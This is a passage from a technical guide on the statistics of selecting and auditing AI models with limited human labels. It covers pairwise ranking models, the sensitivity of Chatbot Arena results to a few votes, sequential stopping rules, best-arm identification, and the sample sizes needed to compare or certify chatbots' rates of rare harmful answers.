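Choosing which pairs to compare may help more than choosing a scoring formula. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) simulated the ranking of 100 items with 500 to 20,000 comparisons. A method based on Swiss chess tournaments, which match players with similar records, was the most accurate over most of that range, ahead of Bradley–Terry scores from random pairs. With an unrestricted budget, a method based on counting wins did best. These simulations measured accuracy across the whole ranking, but an auditor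 usually needs only the top candidates. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) focuses on those by discarding weak candidates early and spending the rest of the budget on the leaders.

### When a single score misleads

The model can't represent preferences that form a cycle. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports one in Chatbot Arena's votes on tasks with images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

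When preferences form a cycle, the ranking depends on how often each pair is compared. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 60 percent of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, all three get the same score. If X and Y are compared three times as often as the other pairs, X ranks first, even though Z usually beats it. If Y and Z are compared most often, Y ranks first.

The Bradley–Terry formula also implies that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, X beats Z by at least the larger of the two margins. This property failed in all four Chatbot Arena datasets that Gharat and colleagues examined. Some of the failures may be noise, since nearly equal models can easily swap order in a finite sample. To test the effect of real departures from the formula, Heckel and colleagues replaced some win rates in a Bradley–Terry model of ten candidates with random numbers. Even when the win rates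 departed only slightly from the formula, two algorithms designed for such models often picked the wrong candidate, while the algorithm that counts wins kept its stated error rate.

All four Arena datasets had a *Condorcet winner*, a model that beats every other model more than half the time. That model need not have the highest average win rate. If X beats both Y and Z 52 percent of the time and Y beats Z 90 percent of the time, X is the Condorcet winner, but Y wins 69 percent of its comparisons overall and gets the higher score. Users of the new system will never see Z, so results against Z should not decide the choice between X and Y. A final round between the two leaders avoids this problem.

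**Ties.** If reviewers call 30 percent of comparisons a tie and X wins 55 percent of the rest, a 95 percent chance of picking X takes about 384 judgments instead of 268. Chatbot Arena's method counts a tie as half a win for each side. Another approach, the Rao–Kupper model, gives ties their own probability:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ − η)))

A larger η makes ties more common. Neither method shows whether the tied answers were both good or both harmful. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of that information from "both bad" votes. In its model, the probability of such a vote is 1/(1 + exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)), so two strong candidates rarely get one. The scores then have a fixed zero and, unlike ordinary preference scores, give some information about absolute quality.

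**Length and style.** Reviewers may favour long or neatly formatted answers whatever their content. The usual correction adds a term to the difference in scores:

θᵢ − θⱼ + β × (difference in length or style)

Suppose that, between equally good answers, the longer one wins 60 percent of the time. If X's answers are always longer than Y's and X wins 55 percent of the time, the corrected model predicts that X would win only 45 percent at equal length. The estimate of β has to come from other pairs, because comparisons between X and Y never vary which model's answer is longer. As with automated judges, the correction can also remove a real advantage when longer answers are better.

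### Scores depend on the prompts

A Bradley–Terry score is an average over the prompts in the comparisons, so a different mix of prompts can reverse the ranking. Suppose X beats Y on 60 percent of short questions but only 30 percent of long documents, and that the old data and the new deployment mix these two types of prompt in the same proportions as in the example of the two message classifiers. X ranks above Y only where short questions make up more than two thirds of the prompts.

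| Prompt mix | X's win rate | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Old data: 90% short, 10% long | 57% | X by 49 points |
| New deployment: 50% short, 50% long | 45% | Y by 35 points |

Frick and colleagues found similar reversals in predictions based on Arena votes, where o1-mini was substantially better than GPT-4o at arithmetic but substantially worse at writing a suspenseful horror story.

If the old comparisons record the prompt type, the auditor can reweight them to match the new mix of prompts. In this example, the auditor needs about 640 old comparisons for a 95 percent chance of picking Y, because only 64 of them involve long documents. About 268 new comparisons drawn from the target pool would give the same chance. With many candidates, the auditor includes the weights in the likelihood. Reweighting still fails if preferences within a prompt type have changed, as they may have if the old voters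 were members of the public and the new users are nurses.

Ranking models separately on narrow prompt types takes far more data. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable Arena ranking for one category takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Requests for SQL, a database language, make up only 0.6 percent of the site's prompts, so collecting enough votes on them would take around a million votes in total. These figures are for ranking many models, and an auditor choosing between two needs far fewer votes.

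Their alternative, *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trains a language model to read a prompt and output a Bradley–Terry score for every candidate:

P(i beats j on prompt z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ(z) − θⱼ(z))))

To rank models for a new deployment, the method predicts their win rates on a sample of the deployment's prompts and fits one overall set of scores to those predictions, which requires no new votes. In tests on Chinese and mathematical prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the ranking from actual votes.

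The drawback is the amount of training data, which included up to 1.5 million votes on 130 models. The method cannot score a candidate outside that set. The tests on Chinese and mathematics also used prompts and voters from the same site as the training data, which favours the method. In a harder test, Frick and colleagues used the system to choose a model for each of 1,000 questions from LiveBench, a benchmark with objective answers. Its choices scored higher overall than any single model in the pool. This shows that the predictions hold for some new prompts, but it does not show that they can rank two close candidates on a hospital's or a bank's own requests.

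### How a few votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated each vote's effect on the difference between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and fitted the model again to confirm the change. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to change the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another.

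In both votes, the second-placed model lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because the fit matches each model's expected wins to its actual wins. A loss with a predicted probability of 5 percent pulls the score down 19 times as strongly as one with a predicted probability of 95 percent.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the search to reversed or added votes. The table shows how many votes changed the top model.

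| Dataset | Votes | Removed, Huang and colleagues | Removed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | about 57,500 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,800 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Adding nine votes was enough on Chatbot Arena. Both searches are approximate and can miss a smaller set, which may explain why their counts differ.

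The percentages are less alarming than they sound. In a contest between two models with N votes, a lead that is just statistically significant is about 1.96√N extra wins. With 57,477 votes, removing 470 of them, or 0.8 percent, would erase that lead. With 3,355 votes, it would take 114, or 3.4 percent. A real lead in a large dataset can therefore depend on a small share of the votes. Many Arena votes involve neither leader, so the threshold for the top two is below 470, but a lead that two votes can erase is still practically a tie, and choosing the wrong model in that case adds almost no regret.

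Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. A wider lead for its top model would also make it more robust, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

The searches also look for the worst case. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed 30 votes at random, the overall ranking hardly moved. Under a stricter test, which counted a swap only if the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped afterwards, causing a swap took 13 times as many changes on average. When they deleted the most influential of the 64 models on Chatbot Arena, along with its 6.2 percent of the votes, 28 others changed places, one of them by ten ranks.

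For a small audit, the same calculation shows which judgments a second expert should check. Upsets involving the leading candidates come first.

### Choosing which outputs to compare

Different wording alone is a poor reason to label a prompt, but a difference in meaning can be a good one. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation*, use it in a method called DiffUse:

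1. Run both candidates on a few hundred prompts and convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Subtract one candidate's embedding from the other's for every prompt.
3. Sort these differences into as many clusters as there are labels in the budget.
4. Have the expert compare the two answers nearest the centre of each cluster.

In DiffUse, prompts on which the two models' answers mean nearly the same thing tend to fall into one large cluster, which often contains more than half of the prompts but gets only one label. The other labels go to prompts on which the answers differ more, where the better model wins more consistently. Clustering the prompts themselves didn't reliably beat random sampling, and labelling only the prompts with the largest differences between answers worked less well than DiffUse.

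In tests on 666 pairs of models and six summarisation and question-answering tasks, DiffUse needed up to 75 percent fewer labels than random sampling to identify the better model. However, the tests replaced expert judgements with automatic scores that compared each answer with a reference, so the saving with real human preferences is unknown. The method also compares only two models at a time and has no guaranteed error rate.

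DiffUse overstates the winner's lead on average because it gives too much weight to prompts where the models' answers differ greatly. This usually helps to pick the right model, but it can also pick the wrong one. Suppose model X wins 55 percent of comparisons on the 90 percent of prompts where the answers are similar, and 20 percent on the rest. X is slightly better, winning 51.5 percent overall. If half of the labels went to the prompts with large differences, X would appear to win only 37.5 percent. Random sampling would give 51.5 percent on average. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* develops other ways to choose outputs for human review, including by how much automatic scores vary and by how diverse the models' outputs are.

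The auditor can also choose which candidates to compare according to the price of their answers. Gharat and colleagues treat each comparison as a duel whose cost is the sum of the two models' prices, c. To rule out candidate m, their method looks for the opponent n with the highest value of

d(p) / (cₘ + cₙ), with d(p) = p × log(2p) + (1 − p) × log(2(1 − p))

where p is m's chance of beating n, and only opponents that beat m count. The numerator measures how much evidence one duel gives that m is the weaker model. Suppose X beats Z 65 percent of the time and Y beats Z 60 percent of the time. At equal prices, X is the better opponent for ruling out Z. If X's answers cost four times as much as the others, Y is.

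On four Arena datasets, taking prices into account reduced the total cost by only 2.4 to 5.9 percent, with a permitted error rate of one in ten billion. The saving would probably be smaller in an audit where people judge the answers, because the expert's fee is the same for every pair. If each comparison in the example also took 20 units of an expert's time, X would be the better opponent again. Changing the stopping rule saved more in most of these tests. A simpler rule based on confidence intervals reduced the average cost by 40 to 48 percent on three datasets and by 4 percent on the fourth.

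## Deciding when to stop labelling

The right number of labels depends on the gap between the candidates, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. A fixed sample of 354 random labels gives a 95 percent chance of picking C over D, but that is far more than the auditor needs to rank A and B, and far too few to rank two models one point apart. With a stopping rule, fixed beforehand and applied after each label, the auditor can adapt the number of labels to the results.

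An auditor can save some labels without affecting which candidate is picked. Each discordant example counts as a win for the candidate that gets it right. If the auditor plans to label 70 disagreements between C and D and pick the leader, the remaining labels cannot change the pick once either candidate has 36 wins. Stopping there saves about a tenth of the labels on average. Larger savings require stopping while further labels could still change the pick.

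### Why repeated checks cause errors

An ordinary test keeps its 5 percent error rate only if the auditor runs it once. Suppose two candidates are equally accurate, and the auditor runs McNemar's test after every label and stops at the first significant result. The first four discordant examples all favour the same candidate 12.5 percent of the time. This gives a statistic of 4/√4 = 2, above the threshold of 1.96, so the auditor declares a false winner. The chance of a false winner rises to 16 percent by the tenth discordant example, 22 percent by the twentieth and 27 percent by the 33rd. Two models that disagreed as often as C and D would produce 33 discordant examples in about 100 random labels. With no limit on labels, the auditor is certain to declare a false winner eventually.

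Stopping this early also leads to wrong picks when C really is better. The first four discordant examples all favour C 11 percent of the time and all favour D 3 percent of the time, so nearly a quarter of the audits that stop there pick D, the worse model.

Adding examples to a finished test because its result was inconclusive is another form of repeated checking. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, call this p-hacking, since it adds a second chance of declaring a false winner.

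One remedy is to plan a few checks and make each one stricter. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual threshold of 1.96, the chance of a false winner is about 14 percent. Pocock's method, which comes from clinical trials, raises the threshold to 2.41 at every check and brings the chance back to 5 percent, but the auditor has to fix the number of checks in advance. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's method to 206 vision-language models. An evaluation can stop when one model is significantly ahead, when the difference is too small to matter, or when a useful difference has become unlikely. For single models, stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points used 80 percent fewer examples than the full benchmark.

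### Wald's test

The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, allows a check after every label. For C and D it works as follows:

1. Choose the smallest gap that matters, here 5 points, and measure how often the candidates disagree, here on 33 percent of examples. With two classes, this takes no labels.
2. Write down two hypotheses. If C leads by 5 points, it wins 19 of every 33 discordant examples. If D leads by 5 points, C wins only 14.
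3. After each discordant example, update the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two hypotheses predict the results so far. A win for C multiplies it by 19/14, and a win for D divides it by the same number. After b wins for C and c for D, it is (19/14)^(b − c), so only the lead matters.
4. Stop when the ratio reaches (1 − α)/α or its inverse, where α is the permitted misselection probability. For 5 percent the threshold is 19. A lead of nine gives a ratio of 15.6 and a lead of ten gives 21.2, so the auditor stops at ten.

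Let p be the chance that a discordant example favours the better candidate, q the chance that it favours the other, and k the required lead. Then

misselection probability = 1 / (1 + (p/q)^k)

average number of discordant examples = k × (1 − 2 × misselection probability) / (p − q)

If the auditor stops at a lead of ten, they wrongly pick D about 4.5 percent of the time and need about 60 discordant examples on average. This takes 182 labels if examples are drawn at random, or 60 if the expert labels only disagreements. A fixed sample with the same probability of error needs about 376 random examples or 122 disagreements, roughly twice as many as Wald's test.

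| Required lead | Misselection probability | Average disagreements labelled | Average random labels | Average disagreements if the models are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.8% | 21 | 64 | 25 |
| 7 | 10.5% | 36 | 110 | 49 |
| 10 | 4.5% | 60 | 182 | 100 |
| 15 | 1.0% | 97 | 294 | 225 |

These are averages, and single audits vary widely. About one in twelve audits of C and D takes more than the 122 disagreements of the fixed design. If the two models are equally good, reaching a lead of ten takes 100 disagreements on average, and about one audit in ten takes more than 200. An auditor with a limited budget therefore also needs a maximum number of labels.

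Wald proved a lower bound on the average sample size of any test with given error rates for two such hypotheses. The rule for C and D meets this bound exactly, because the lead changes by one at a time and can't overshoot ten. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, calculated the average sample size of Wald's test on purchase and visit rates from an e-mail marketing experiment, where overshooting is possible. It was 2 to 14 percent above the bound.

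**When the true gap differs.** The guarantee of about 4.5 percent holds only if the true gap is at least the 5 points assumed in advance. The next table keeps the required lead at ten and the disagreement rate at 33 percent.

| True gap | Misselection probability | Average disagreements labelled | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.2% | 33 | 0.02 points |
| 5 points | 4.5% | 60 | 0.23 points |
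| 2.5 points | 18% | 85 | 0.45 points |
| 1 point | 35% | 97 | 0.35 points |

When the true gap is one point, the auditor picks the wrong model about a third of the time, but that model is only one point worse. Whatever the gap, the average regret stays below about 0.46 points. This rule needs at most about 303 labels on average, whereas a fixed random sample needs about 450 for the same guarantee. The rule therefore suits an auditor who has to deploy one of the models, but reaching the required lead doesn't prove a 5-point gap.

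The wrong assumption can also waste labels. A lead of three would be enough for A and B. It would take about five discordant examples on average, with a 2.3 percent chance of choosing the wrong model. Requiring a lead of ten would take 18 discordant examples, or 200 random labels.

### Betting tests

*Betting tests* don't need a gap chosen in advance, and they can show that one model is better. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before seeing each discordant example, stakes a share s of the current wealth on C. A win for C multiplies the wealth by 1 + s, and a win for D multiplies it by 1 − s.

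If the models are equally accurate, this is a fair game, so no way of choosing stakes has a positive expected profit. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence at the 5 percent level that C is better, even if the auditor has checked after every label. Statisticians call such a running measure of evidence an *e-process*.

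The best constant stake on C against D is 19/33 − 14/33, or about 0.15 of the current wealth. With this stake, the wealth takes about 260 discordant examples on average to reach 20, while Wald's test takes 60. The betting test needs more because it has to rule out a tie, whereas Wald's test only has to decide which model is 5 points ahead. With a fixed sample, there is the same difference in labels needed between testing and choosing.

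An auditor who doesn't know the gap can adjust the stake using past results only, or spread the money over many stakes. Spreading it evenly over all possible win rates gives

wealth = 2ⁿ / [(n + 1) × (number of ways to choose b of n examples)]

where n is b + c. After 19 wins for C and 14 for D, the wealth is only 0.31, so the bets have lost money and there is no evidence yet against a tie. If C kept winning at its true rate, the wealth would reach 20 after about 510 discordant examples.

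Running a similar test against every possible gap, not only zero, produces a *confidence sequence*. After each label, the sequence contains the gaps whose tests still have wealth below 1/α. At α = 5 percent, the true gap has at least a 95 percent chance of staying inside the sequence for the entire audit. An auditor who wants to show that one model is better keeps labelling until the sequence excludes zero. If a regret of up to one point is acceptable, the auditor can stop once the sequence excludes every gap at which the leader is more than one point worse.

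In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) build such sequences for the accuracy of one new model, using earlier models' results to decide which questions to ask. The sequence stays valid even when predictions based on those results are wrong, though it may narrow more slowly. In their experiments on synthetic data, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than the adaptive rules.

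In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run an e-process in each direction for every pair of models. They limit the chance of any false claim on the leaderboard and report a pair as unresolved if neither direction has enough evidence. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, they resolved 41 of the 45 pairs among ten models after two complete runs. The strongest competing method needed about three times as many runs. These comparisons account for randomness in the models' answers to a fixed set of questions, so they don't show how the models would rank on new inputs.

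### Dropping weak candidates

With more than two candidates, an auditor can stop testing the weak ones early, as Heckel and colleagues' algorithm does with paired comparisons. Statisticians study this as *best-arm identification*, a name that comes from slot machines. Each candidate is an arm, and a *pull* scores one candidate on one example. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy*, describe the standard elimination method:

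1. Set a coarse precision ε, such as 25 points.
2. Score every remaining candidate on enough examples to estimate its accuracy to within roughly ε. The number needed is proportional to 1/ε².
3. Drop every candidate whose score is below the leader's by more than a fixed multiple of ε.
4. Halve ε and repeat until one candidate remains.

Each halving quadruples the number of examples per candidate, so a candidate 20 points behind needs about a sixteenth as many pulls as one 5 points behind. Apart from constants, the total is

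Σ (1/Δᵢ²) × log((1/δ) × log(1/Δᵢ))

where Δᵢ is candidate i's distance behind the best and δ is the permitted misselection probability. The best candidate counts with the runner-up's distance.

Eliminating weak candidates saves the most labels when each output needs its own judgment. If the same label can score every classifier's prediction on an input, dropping a weak classifier saves computing time but doesn't reduce the number of randomly chosen inputs to label. It does save labels if the expert labels only the inputs on which the candidates disagree, because the remaining candidates disagree on fewer inputs.

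### The least that identification can cost

No procedure that keeps its misselection probability below δ for every possible set of accuracies can beat the following bound:

average number of pulls ≥ T* × (1 − 2δ) × ln((1 − δ)/δ)

T* is the *characteristic time*, which measures how hard the candidates are to separate. For normally distributed scores with variance 1, Huang, Hou and Tan (2026), in *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention*, give it as

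1/T* = max over w of min over i of [w₁wᵢ / (w₁ + wᵢ)] × Δᵢ²/2

Here w₁ is the share of pulls given to the best candidate, wᵢ is rival i's share, and the minimum is reached at the rival that is hardest to rule out. With two candidates, an even split is best and gives T* = 8/Δ², or 8σ²/Δ² if the variance is σ² rather than 1.

Balsubramani calculated T* for 34 image classifiers, using their accuracies on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* The best two differ by 1.6 points, and T* is 3,481. At a misselection probability of 5 percent, the second factor in the bound is 2.65, so even an ideal procedure needs more than 9,200 pulls on average.

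At a misselection probability of 10 percent, the lower bound is about 6,100 pulls, each of which scores one model on one image. Two leading algorithms, Track-and-Stop and T3C, needed 9 to 15 times as many, or at least 55,000, with a stopping threshold proven to keep the error rate within 10 percent. Scoring all 34 models on all of the roughly 2,000 images takes only about 68,000. The proven threshold is extremely conservative. Even for the set of accuracies hardest to distinguish from the true one, the estimated chance of picking the wrong model was at most two millionths of the permitted 10 percent. A looser threshold needed far fewer pulls and stayed within the permitted error rate in the experiments, but it has not been proven to do so in general.

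These counts are much higher than the label counts for two classifiers, partly because in the theory every pull uses a new random image, so models are not compared on the same images. Each pull also scores only one model, whereas one label can score all 34. If the best two disagreed on 5 percent of images, about 530 random labels would give a 95 percent chance of ranking those two correctly. Scoring all 34 models on those images would take about 18,000 model runs, almost twice the bound, but the expert would label only 530 images.

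### Using predictions to stop sooner

Predicted scores can reduce the number of pulls, provided that real scores correct their errors. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, present a method called PULSE for a fixed budget of model runs. It scores next the model with the highest value of

estimated accuracy + √(a / number of examples scored)

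where a controls how much the method favours models with few scores. PULSE predicts missing scores from earlier models' results on the same questions, then uses the model's actual scores to remove the average error, much as FAQ does for a single model.

In tests with 1,000 or more models, PULSE found the best model 95 percent of the time with up to 46 percent fewer runs than the same method without predictions. The version that used the predictions without the correction gave the worst results of the three. PULSE needs scored results from earlier models on the same questions, which an auditor with a new target pool usually doesn't have.

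An automated judge or another predictor can instead supply a proxy score for each pull. As with prediction-powered estimates, if the correlation ρ between proxy and true scores is known, the number of pulls falls to a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original. Ma and colleagues show that estimating ρ from the same few labels makes early stopping unsafe. If the true correlation is 0.7 but the estimate from the first labels is 0.9, the auditor would calculate the remaining variance as 0.19 instead of 0.51 and stop after little more than a third of the labels needed.

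PROBE calculates a cautious upper limit on the remaining variance and keeps sampling until the candidates are far enough apart under that limit. In a replay of car-loan pricing data, proxies shortened the search by up to 61 percent. The guarantee assumes normally distributed scores and a known average proxy score for each candidate. The initial estimate of the variance also uses some labels, even when the proxy is good.

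### Stopping when a score is precise

A stopping rule designed to measure each model's score precisely may stop at the wrong time for ranking the models. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. It stops testing when the *credible interval*, the range that contains the score with 97 percent probability under a Bayesian model, is narrower than a chosen width. It can also stop when further tests hardly narrow the interval.

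Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item. With a width of 5 points, it removed 57 to 97 percent of the planned trials. Stopping early changed scores by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 points at most. Much of the saving comes from avoiding repeated attempts at the same item, so it may not reduce the number of audit labels.

An auditor who wants a ranking should apply the stopping rule to the difference between candidates rather than to each candidate's score. If the rule is applied to each score, two candidates one point apart can both meet the precision target while their order is still uncertain, and testing may continue long after the choice is obvious when the gap is 30 points. For scores near zero, optstop requires more evidence so that it doesn't stop before rare events can appear.

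### Only a few dozen trials

Robot tests often allow only 10 to 60 trials per setting because a person has to reset the scene each time. Snyder and colleagues developed STEP, a test for comparing two control programs under such a limit. The evaluator sets the permitted error rate and the maximum number of trials. For each number of trials, STEP calculates which combinations of successes are strong enough evidence to stop. It spreads the permitted error over the planned trials and keeps the total within the limit whatever success rate two equally good programs share. If the evidence is still too weak after the last trial, the test ends without selecting a program.

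Knowing the maximum number of trials helps because the test doesn't have to reserve part of its error rate for trials that will never happen. STEP needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than the best existing sequential tests, with the largest savings in close comparisons. But small gaps are still hard to prove under any stopping rule. With independent samples, detecting the 5-point gap between C and D with 80 percent power would take about 1,468 trials of each, so a test limited to 60 would nearly always end without a decision. STEP also uses only each program's total successes, so an auditor who scored both models on the same examples would lose the benefit of pairing.

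### Choosing examples and stopping early

An auditor can combine active sampling with a stopping rule if each example's chance of selection depends only on past results. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, divides the inputs into groups and gives each label the weighted score

Z = (group's share of the target pool / group's chance of selection) × (difference between the two models' scores)

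The average of Z equals the true gap even if selection probabilities change after every label, so one confidence sequence can cover the whole audit. This requires every group in the target pool to keep some chance of being selected.

For A and B, giving 65 percent of labels to long messages minimizes the variance, lowering it from 0.0875 to 0.080. This would save about 9 percent of the labels in a fixed sample. But a discordant short message then counts 1.44 times, compared with once under random sampling. A confidence sequence for bounded scores has to allow for the largest possible value, so it may be no narrower than before. Hsu and Shekhar found the same problem in betting tests, where the stakes must be small when the chance of selection is very small.

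Separate guarantees for each group require more labels. In Hait's simplest case, where J groups are equally large and equally variable, valid intervals for every group require at least J times as many labels. An auditor who needs only the overall ranking should use one interval for the overall gap.

A simpler method for two classifiers is to have the expert label their disagreements in random order. Each label is then an ordinary win for one candidate, so Wald's test and the betting tests work without weights. CODA and Model Selector choose examples without known selection probabilities, so their labels cannot be weighted, and a count of wins between their two finalists has to start from zero on fresh labels.

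### When the budget runs out

Some audits will reach their maximum number of labels without a winner. *Active Model Selection* (Madani, Lizotte and Greiner, 2004), an early study of this problem, judges a method by the average regret of the model it picks at the end. Finding the best testing order is computationally hard in general, but a simple rule worked well when all candidates had the same cost and the same prior chances. The rule is to test one model until it fails, then move to the next. The paper also shows that the most uncertain model is not always the best to test next, because its result may have no chance of changing the pick.

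Where the auditor may decline to choose, Huang and colleagues set separate limits on the chance δ of a wrong pick and the chance α of no pick. They assume that the candidates' true scores come from a known normal distribution. Near-ties then account for most of the cost, because T* grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best two. For small δ and α, the minimum average number of pulls is proportional to

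[1 + ln((α + δ)/δ)] / (α + δ)

With δ at 1 percent, this expression is 100 if the auditor must always choose and about 31 if the auditor may decline 10 percent of the time. The formula omits constants, so the actual reduction may differ, but declining to decide the closest comparisons clearly removes much of the labelling.

Suppose the auditor of C and D required a lead of ten wins but could label only 100 randomly chosen examples, and the count ended at 19 wins to 14. The auditor should report the planned rule, the maximum number of labels, the number used and both win counts, and describe the comparison as unresolved. The auditor should not call the models equal, because an ordinary 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about −6 to 16 points, and a confidence sequence would be wider.

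The report can still recommend C if one of the two models must be deployed. With no prior preference between them, the probability that C is better is about 80 percent, and the expected regret from deploying it is about 0.6 points. If D is already in use and the likely gain doesn't justify switching, keeping D is reasonable. Labelling can also continue, but Wald's test must then carry on from the existing lead of five, and a betting test from its existing wealth. Restarting from zero after every disappointing result would make it more likely that a model wins by chance.

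## Safety audits with rare failures and few labels

The candidate models in the earlier examples fail often, so even a small sample contains many errors. A well-trained chatbot gives harmful answers far less often, so a few hundred labelled answers may not include any harmful ones.

Suppose that chatbot E gives a harmful answer to 1 percent of target prompts and chatbot F to 0.5 percent, and that their failures are independent. The share of prompts on which exactly one of them fails is

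0.01 × 0.995 + 0.005 × 0.99 = 1.49%

A random sample of 100 prompts contains none of these discordant prompts about 22 percent of the time. F has fewer failures than E in only about 47 percent of samples of this size, the two tie in 35 percent, and E has fewer failures in the other 18 percent.

### How many prompts a ranking takes

The variance of the paired difference is 0.0149 − 0.005², or 0.014875. The formula for random samples then gives

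N = 1.645² × 0.014875 / 0.005² ≈ 1,610

shared prompts for a 95 percent chance of picking F. With two answers to judge for each prompt, this means 3,220 judgments.

Wald's test, which stops once one chatbot has a required lead, takes fewer prompts. F does better on about 67 percent of discordant prompts. If the auditor stops when one chatbot is ahead by five, the misselection probability is 3 percent and the audit takes about 940 prompts on average. A lead of four would take about 710 on average, but the misselection probability would be 5.8 percent.

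Scoring both chatbots on the same prompts barely reduces the variance here, because their failures are independent. In the most favourable case, F fails only on prompts where E also fails. F then passes every prompt on which their results differ, and about 460 prompts are enough.

A conventional test needs many more prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that detecting a drop in failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent takes 3,679 prompts per model, with separate samples, a one-sided error rate of 5 percent and 80 percent power. None of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined reaches 80 percent power for this comparison. For four of these suites, the table gives the chance of picking the better model, calculated with the formula for two candidates, and the upper limit on the failure rate that a test with no failures would establish.

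| Suite | Prompts | Power | Chance of picking the safer model | 95% upper limit if no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 74% | 1.19% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 79% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 83% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 97% | 0.14% |

The power figures depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed harm rates, so they don't measure the quality of the suites. XSTest's 250 prompts measure how often a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Half of the eight suites have adequate power to detect a drop in a more common harm from 8 to 4 percent.

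### Certifying a single model

If a model's harm rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To certify that the rate is below p with 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs a clean result on

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

prompts. That is 299 for a limit of 1 percent, 2,995 for 0.1 percent and 29,956 for 0.01 percent. A handy approximation is 3/p.

For the 1 percent limit, a sample that allows one failure needs 473 prompts, and one that allows two needs 628. The auditor has to choose among these plans in advance. Extending the sample from 299 prompts to 473 after finding one failure gives the model two chances to pass, which raises the false certification rate from 5 to 7.6 percent.

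A model whose failure rate is well below the limit can still fail the audit. F, whose rate is half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 prompts without a failure, while a model with a rate of 0.1 percent has a 74 percent chance. For F to have an 80 percent chance of certification, the audit needs about 1,950 prompts and must allow up to 12 failures.

An auditor also learns little from certification about which model is safer. Two chatbots with harm rates of 0.1 and 0.01 percent would both give no harmful responses to the same 299 prompts about 72 percent of the time. The auditor could then certify that both rates are below 1 percent but would have no basis for ranking the models.

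**How much a clean result should change one's mind.** Kaur compares two hypotheses, an unsafe rate and a rate half as high. The evidence from a clean result is the ratio of its probabilities under the two:

((1 − safe rate) / (1 − unsafe rate))ⁿ

| Unsafe rate | Odds in favour of the lower rate after 520 clean prompts | Chance that an unsafe model is clean on 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed for 10 to 1 |
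|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 | 94.9% | 46,049 |

The odds in the table assume both hypotheses were equally likely at first. Finding no failures in 520 prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1 percent but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01 percent. Even one failure in 520 prompts favours a rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent by nearly 7 to 1, because a rate of 1 percent would produce about five failures. One failure also favours a rate of 0.1 percent over 0.05 percent by 1.5 to 1.

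All these numbers hold only if the prompts are independent and drawn from the deployment. Test suites often contain many variants of one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the design effect is 3.4, which raises the number of prompts needed from 299 to roughly 1,000. Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. By text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as close to one another as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to real attacks, but Kaur had no data on those. A clean result on a public suite is therefore not enough to certify the harm rate on the target pool.

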